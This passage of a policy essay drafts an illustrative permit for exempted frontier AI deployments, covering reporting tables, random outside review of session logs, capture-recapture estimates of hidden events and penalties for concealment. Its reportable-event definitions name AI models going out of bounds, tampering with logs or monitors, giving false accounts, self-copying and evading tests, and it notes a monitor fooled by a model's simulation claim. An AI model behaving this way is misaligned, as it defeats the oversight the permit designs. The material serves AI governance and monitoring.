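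Most of what the public needs is less sensitive. A developer can usually say that an event happened, how severe it was, how much the model was used, and whether it has fixed the fault, without revealing the method. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the complete transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Anthropic also released the transcript of its own Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, which suggests that companies can sometimes publish more than cautious legal advice might recommend.

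Delaying publication can help when a fault is repairable. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix the fault before publishing the details. This doesn't work for a model that people have downloaded, because the old copies remain. Nor does it work for dangerous biological knowledge, which remains dangerous after the developer has fixed the model that revealed it.

The larger risk for a reporting condition is that developers will withhold embarrassing findings by calling them hazardous. If a developer has 40 serious findings and publishes 30, readers need to know that ten are missing and that someone outside the company has read them and agreed that they are dangerous. The developer can describe the ten in broad categories, although even naming the kind of attack a model helps with can show criminals what to try. Criminals learn almost nothing from the number of withheld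 findings, and without it the public would think there had been only 30.

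## A worked permit for an exempted frontier AI deployment

A permit has to relax some rule, and no law in force contains a suitable one for frontier AI. The best candidate is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November 2026. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development but outlines a law that would slow it down. The law would include a speed limit, under which a company that has trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

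The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that the legal wait would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that Anthropic's own version exempts safety and security work.

The wait is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have suggested exemptions from it. The permit drafted here is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that a 60-day wait has become law and that a developer wants to use its new model for capabilities research immediately.

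The developer would be able to use its finished model two months earlier, which should be worth a lot. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he was describing a delay in training a model.

The public would lose some of the slowdown from the waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model and found that the wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If that forecast is right, exempting every developer would give up those four months.

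In return, the regulator would learn how a new model behaves in real work, which tests can't reliably show if the model detects signs that it is being tested. But after 60 days the developer no longer needs the exemption. The FAA lost its data on drone flights in much the same way, when most operators stopped needing exemptions. The developer must therefore agree at the start to report for 12 months.

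### Clause 1: register the questions and definitions

Before the first session, the developer files the questions the deployment should answer and its definitions of reportable events. The filing requires the regulator's approval, and the regulator publishes it the same day. Every later change includes a date and a reason.

A session is one task, from the instruction until the model finishes or somebody stops it. It includes the work of any other agents the model starts. The registered questions might be how often the model breaks its limits and how many of those cases the developer's own monitoring catches.

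| Reportable event | Definition |
|---|---|
| Out of bounds | The model uses a system, account or data that its instructions did not cover |
| Tampering | The model changes or disables a log, monitor, test or scoring program without permission |
| False account | The model's report to staff contradicts the log of what it did |
| Near miss | A safeguard or a person stops the model from doing any of these |
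| Other danger | The model puts a person or an outside system at risk in some other way |

The developer counts sessions that contain at least one event, and separately records how many actions each session involved. Without this rule, the same behaviour could be counted as 19 events or as one, as in AISI's July exercise.

Registering measures in advance stops a developer from choosing the most flattering one after seeing the results. The precedent is clinical trial registration, which may have helped journals report failed antidepressant trials more accurately.

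A developer can still propose narrow definitions. For example, it might define "out of bounds" to include opening a forbidden file but not trying and failing to open one. The last two rows of the table limit this, and so does publication, because outsiders can object to a definition before there are any numbers based on it.

### Clause 2: report exposure every month

> The developer reports each month's sessions and events by the 15th of the following month, broken down by model version, task length and what the model could access.

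The developer's first report might look like this, leaving out the breakdown by version and task length:

| What the model could access | Sessions | Sessions with a reported event | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test systems | 84,000 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Company code and data | 30,000 | 18 | 6 |
| Training systems, monitors or the open internet | 6,000 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 120,000 | 40 | 3.3 |

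The precedent is Zoox's exemption, under which NHTSA received the mileage of every car, but not broken down by type of road. That breakdown matters because a developer can lower its overall event rate by adding easy work. If the developer here ran another 120,000 sessions on isolated systems, it would add about six events, and its overall rate would fall from 3.3 to 1.9. The rates in the three rows would stay the same, so a reader could see that the model had not improved.

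A developer could still split one large job into fifty small sessions, or label a risky session as isolated. An inspector can compare the number of sessions with the developer's records of computing use. The reviewer described in the next clause can check the labels. The permit should also cover every model derived from the exempted one, or the developer could move awkward work to a slightly altered copy.

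### Clause 3: let an outsider read a random sample

The developer keeps a complete log of every session for at least a year and sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of each log within a day. After the developer files its monthly report, the regulator draws 30,000 sessions at random. An outside reviewer reads them without seeing the developer's list of events.

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log. If anyone later edits the log, the code no longer matches.

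Suppose each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an event. The chance that a sample of 30,000 contains none is

*(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05*

so the reviewer would miss all the events about 5% of the time. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every event. One who recognises only half would find nothing about 22% of the time, and would need 60,000 sessions to get back to 5%.

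At ten minutes a session, reading 30,000 sessions takes 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 31 people. The regulator can reduce this by sampling more heavily where events are likely. If 90% of events occur in the tenth of sessions with the most access, the rate there is 9 in 10,000. Reading about 3,300 of those sessions then gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one event, and takes three or four people a month. The regulator should still read some of the other sessions, because a developer that knew nobody read them could hide events there.

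An AI model could do a first reading, but it shouldn't be the only reader, because it might accept another model's claim to be in a simulation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did.

**Estimating hidden events.** The regulator can also compare the two lists, as one could compare a company's fault log with a survey of users, to estimate how many events neither side found. In the example, the developer reported 40 events. The reviewer finds 20, including 10 of those 40, so the estimated total is

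*40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80*

The two lists contain 50 different events, so about 30 are on neither. With numbers this small, the true total could plausibly be from about 60 to 140.

The estimate assumes that:

- both lists cover the same month and use the same definitions
- everything on the lists is a real event, and the regulator has matched the duplicates correctly
- the reviewer is no more likely to find the events that the developer reported than the ones it didn't.

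The last assumption is the weakest. Drawing the sessions at random makes obvious events no more likely to be sampled than subtle ones, but the reviewer may still overlook the subtle ones, which would make the estimate too low.

The regulator can use the sample to check roughly how many events the reviewer misses. The reviewer read a quarter of the month's 120,000 sessions and found 20 events, which also suggests a total of 80. If the reviewer had found only 10, five of which the developer had reported, comparing the reviewer's list with the developer's would still give 80, but multiplying the reviewer's count by four would give only 40. The regulator could then infer that the reviewer was recognising about half of the events in the sample.

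The order of the steps also matters, because a developer that knew which sessions the reviewer would read could report all 20 events in them and 20 of the 60 elsewhere. Every event the reviewer found would then be on the developer's list, and the estimate would be 40 instead of 80.

Utah also requires monthly reviews of a sample, but the reviewers in its first AI prescribing pilot worked for the company. An outside reviewer stops a developer from grading itself, but can't find anything that the developer or the model kept out of the logs.

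### Clause 4: expand when the data arrive

The developer may run up to 120,000 sessions in the first month, of which up to 6,000 may have the highest level of access. Both limits quadruple once the reviewer confirms that the developer has delivered complete reports and logs for that month. The number of events does not affect the limits.

NHTSA similarly limited Zoox to 50 cars until it had a full month of reports. The limits don't depend on good results, so the developer has less reason to hide a bad month.

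It also rewards speed, because the limits apply only during the 60-day wait. A developer that submits complete data on day 32 can use the higher limits for up to four weeks, less the time the reviewer needs. One that submits them on day 45 gets two weeks at most.

A developer could keep its first month quiet by giving the model only easy tasks. It would gain less from this because high-access sessions have a separate limit, so the developer still couldn't give the model a larger share of risky work after a quiet month.

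The deployment could expand even while it is going badly, so the regulator needs a separate power to stop it, for example if the model attacks an outside system or copies itself to another computer. This power gives the developer a reason to hide those events, so the permit should list them in advance and promise a shorter stop to a developer that reports one promptly. Similarly, Parekh reports in a second post that Amodei wants a government power to block training to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

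### Clause 5: punish concealment much more than events

The regulator does not fine the developer for an event that the developer reports within five days of discovering it. A stop lasts only until the developer has fixed the fault. If the developer conceals an event, it loses the permit and must wait longer before using its next model. This clause does not affect the claims of anyone who is harmed.

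Suppose a developer gains 10 by hiding an event, and the regulator catches one hidden event in ten. Hiding doesn't pay if

*0.1 × penalty > 10*

so the penalty must exceed 100. The regulator could get a one in ten chance by having the reviewer read a quarter of the sessions and recognise 40% of the hidden events in them.

It can also use a smaller penalty. If it caught one event in four, the penalty would only have to exceed 40. If it treated reports so leniently that hiding an event gained the developer only 2, the penalty would have to exceed 20. With both changes, the penalty would only have to exceed 8.

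The penalty also has to grow with the number of hidden events. A developer that hides ten gains 100, and if the regulator catches each independently, the chance that it catches at least one is 65%. A single penalty of 101 would cost the developer about 66 on average, so the developer would still gain by hiding ten events, even though it would lose by hiding one. The regulator should apply the penalty to each hidden event. Once it has proved that the developer concealed some events, it could use the estimate in clause 3 for the total number hidden.

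California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too low. With a one in ten chance of detection, it deters a developer only if hiding an event is worth less than $100,000. Extra waiting time is a better penalty, because the developer wanted the exemption to save time. If hiding an event avoids a five-day stop, the penalty at the same odds of detection should be more than 50 extra days.

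Employees can raise the chance of detection. According to Kodama and Chen, California gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a catastrophic danger. A permit could give the same protection to everyone who works on the exempted deployment, including contractors, and extend it to reports of decisions not to look for events.

Pilots have sent reports to NASA since 1976 under a similar promise of leniency. The Right to Try Act also protected drug makers but produced little evidence, perhaps because nobody had to look for harm. This permit therefore also requires its holder to look for harm.

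The lenient treatment should apply only to the regulator's own penalties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Such liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm as well as report it.

A developer could still send hundreds of trivial reports to look candid, as some companies may have done under EPA's audit policy. Minor events should therefore go into the monthly table, and only severe ones into separate reports. A developer could also delay "discovering" an event, so the five days should run from the event itself if the developer's registered monitoring should have caught it.

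### Clause 6: publish even if the developer gives up

> On dates fixed in the permit, the regulator publishes every registered measure under the developer's name, whether or not the developer has finished the deployment.

After the first month, the public would read something like this, together with the exposure table:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 120,000 |
| Events the developer reported | 40 |
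| Sessions the reviewer read | 30,000 |
| Events the reviewer found | 20, of which the developer had reported 10 |
| Estimated total | 80 (roughly 60 to 140) |
| Findings withheld as hazardous | 3 |
| Changes to definitions | None |

Without this clause, developers could leave bad results unpublished, as happened with many failed antidepressant trials. Suppose five developers have 1, 2, 3, 8 and 16 events per 10,000 sessions, and the worst two abandon their permits without publishing. Readers would see an average of 2 instead of 6.

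The regulator writes the report from files it already has, so a developer can't prevent publication by quitting, missing a deadline or going bankrupt. But the developer can still choose whether to apply. It might first use the model for safety work, which the wait may not cover, and apply only if the model behaved well. The permit should therefore require the developer to disclose all earlier use of the model and any events it found during that use.

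Naming the developers also encourages readers to rank them. California's disengagement reports showed that rankings can be badly misleading when companies do different work, so the regulator should compare developers only within the same type of task and level of access.

### Clause 7: send hazardous details through a restricted channel

The developer may ask to withhold a detail that would help someone cause serious harm. The reviewer decides within 30 days and reconsiders each withheld finding every six months. The regulator and a few approved experts may read the complete finding, and the public report gives the number of withheld findings.

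Amodei's plan contains a similar division. As Parekh describes it, companies would disclose serious incidents but share the sensitive details only with independent evaluators or regulators.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that who receives information should depend on its content. Details of how a company develops its models would go only to government. Information on risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a technique for controlling a model may also contribute to its capabilities. The overlap would be large in this deployment because the model is used to improve other models.

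AISI and Anthropic restricted access to the transcripts of the July incident but still published long analyses, so a restricted channel needn't prevent a useful public account.

The clause stops a developer from calling a finding hazardous just because it is embarrassing, as long as the reviewer is willing to disagree. It can't help much with borderline cases, and with fewer readers, more errors will go unnoticed. A collection of ways to defeat safeguards would also attract thieves, so wherever possible the files should stay on the developer's premises and the experts should read them there.

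### Clause 8: protect outside testers

> From the first session, testers chosen by the regulator may use the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. The developer may not sue them, suspend their accounts or end their access for testing in good faith, and may not edit their conclusions.

The reviewer examines what happened in ordinary work, while testers try to provoke failures that have not yet occurred there. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice already calls for evaluators to have adequate computing power, documentation and staff, and where appropriate access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, or about four weeks, so a full round of testing would fit within a 60-day wait.

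Amodei would go further and put evaluators with employee-like access inside companies. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site.

A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, so researchers who do this uninvited risk a suspended account or a lawsuit, even if their aim is to warn the public. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith safety research. A permit could make this promise binding. Testers would still have to keep users' data private and give the developer time to fix a dangerous fault before publishing the details.

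Testers' access should not depend on the developer's permission, as METR's did at Anthropic. Under this clause, a developer couldn't replace a critical tester with a friendlier one. It could still give testers a version of the model that behaves more safely, so the regulator should compare the digital fingerprint of the testers' model with that of the model the developer's staff use.

### Privacy and trade secrets

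A random sample of the logs will contain material unrelated to safety, such as an employee's complaint about a manager or customer data used in an experiment. The reviewer can read the logs on the developer's premises, after software has removed names, and take away only counts and descriptions of events. This is a reasonable answer for internal research because most of the people in the logs are employees, whom the developer can warn in advance.

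This approach would be much less convincing for a public chatbot, because thirty thousand random conversations would include many about illness, divorce and debt, and removing a name doesn't always hide who somebody is. The regulator should ask those users for consent, even though the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also take a smaller sample, though that would miss more.

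Trade secrets are the more serious problem for internal research, because the logs would reveal how the developer is building its next model. A developer with a permit would probably want to redact as heavily as Anthropic did in METR's assessment. The regulator can let the developer leave its methods out of the public report, but not its exposure, its events, the reviewer's findings or the number of redactions, since a rival couldn't learn how to train a model from these.

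Reviewers would still learn valuable secrets and might then go to work for a rival. The permit could bar them from working for another frontier developer for a year or two. Some good candidates would refuse the job on those terms, so the regulator would have to pay well.

### Can a regulator do the work?

Kolt and colleagues say that to use safety reports, a government body needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal power to act, and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will need to develop. Anthropic (2026) encourages policymakers to tailor the duties in its proposed framework to their jurisdiction's capacity and authority.

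A permit that sent every log to a small office would bury the important events, as uninformative drug reports did at FDA.

This permit requires the regulator to read much less because the reviewer does most of the work. If reviewers cost $150 an hour, reading 30,000 sessions a month would cost $750,000 a month, or $9 million over the 12 months. That is 1.8% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the stricter tier of California's law. Sampling mainly the riskiest sessions would cut the cost by almost nine-tenths. The developer should pay the regulator, which then hires the reviewer, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

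However, even with enough money, a regulator can't hire competent reviewers quickly. Reviewers have to recognise when an agent has tampered with an experiment, and most people with that skill work for the developers. If a regulator can hire only four of them, it should issue one permit rather than five.

### Why would a developer apply?

A developer can refuse these terms, wait 60 days, and use its previous model in the meantime. By Gould and Bostock's reasoning, that model is not much worse. The permit therefore has to be less of a burden to the developer than doing slightly worse research for those 60 days.

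Some developers will think it does, given how close the race is. As another incentive, Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some. A developer without a permit would then not learn about faults that others had found.

If nobody applies, the regulator gets no data, but the full waiting period still applies. A developer's refusal to apply is therefore less worrying than it would be if the developer could go ahead without a permit. The regulator doesn't need to weaken the terms to attract applicants, though it may feel pressure to if its superiors judge the programme by the number of permits.

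The greater danger is that developers will avoid needing a permit. The wait applies only to a significantly more capable model, so a developer could call its new model a minor improvement, much as Tesla certified its Cybercab itself instead of asking for an exemption. An independent evaluator should decide whether a model is capable enough for the wait to apply.

The developers that do apply may also be unusual. They might be the most confident in their safeguards, or the furthest behind and the most desperate to catch up. The evidence would show how their models behaved, but it might not apply to the rest of the industry.

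### Learning from deployments that may be unsafe

Some critics would object to the permit itself, because the wait exists to stop AI from speeding up its own development and the permit lets a developer do that in exchange for better evidence. They already consider the wait too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown, since making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just slow down a little.

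The statistics support part of this objection. If the reviewer could check all 120,000 sessions in the first month and found no severe event, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 40,000, by the rule of three. Suppose the true rate were one in a million and a single event would be a catastrophe. The first month would then have about an 11% chance of causing one and an 89% chance of producing a report with no sign of the danger. Data from a permit can't justify that risk.

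Consent is also a problem, because nobody can ask everyone who might suffer if a developer lost control of a model. By contrast, patients who take an unapproved drug have agreed to it, and Zoox had to tell its riders about the exemption before they boarded.

The best reply is that the wait only postpones the activity. On day 61 the developer may use the same model for the same research, perhaps without any duty to report what happens. Under the permit, the research starts up to 60 days earlier, but the regulator gets a year of exposure data, outside review and published results. If the model is dangerous in a way that appears once in a few thousand sessions, the first month's reports could reveal this while the limits are still low.

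This reply is weaker if the developer would have used the 60 days to find and fix faults. It fails if legislators can get the same evidence without an exemption, which they could do by requiring every developer to meet the eight conditions once its wait is over. That requirement would cover all frontier models and keep the full slowdown, so it is better than the permit wherever a legislature is willing to pass it.

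Where it isn't, a regulator could exempt less. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, and a law could allow that work during the wait only for developers that accept the reporting conditions. The model would look for faults instead of building its successor, but it would still do real tasks with real access, so the reviewer would have real sessions to read. The regulator would mainly have to police the boundary between safety work and other research, because a developer in a hurry will label a lot of other research as safety work.
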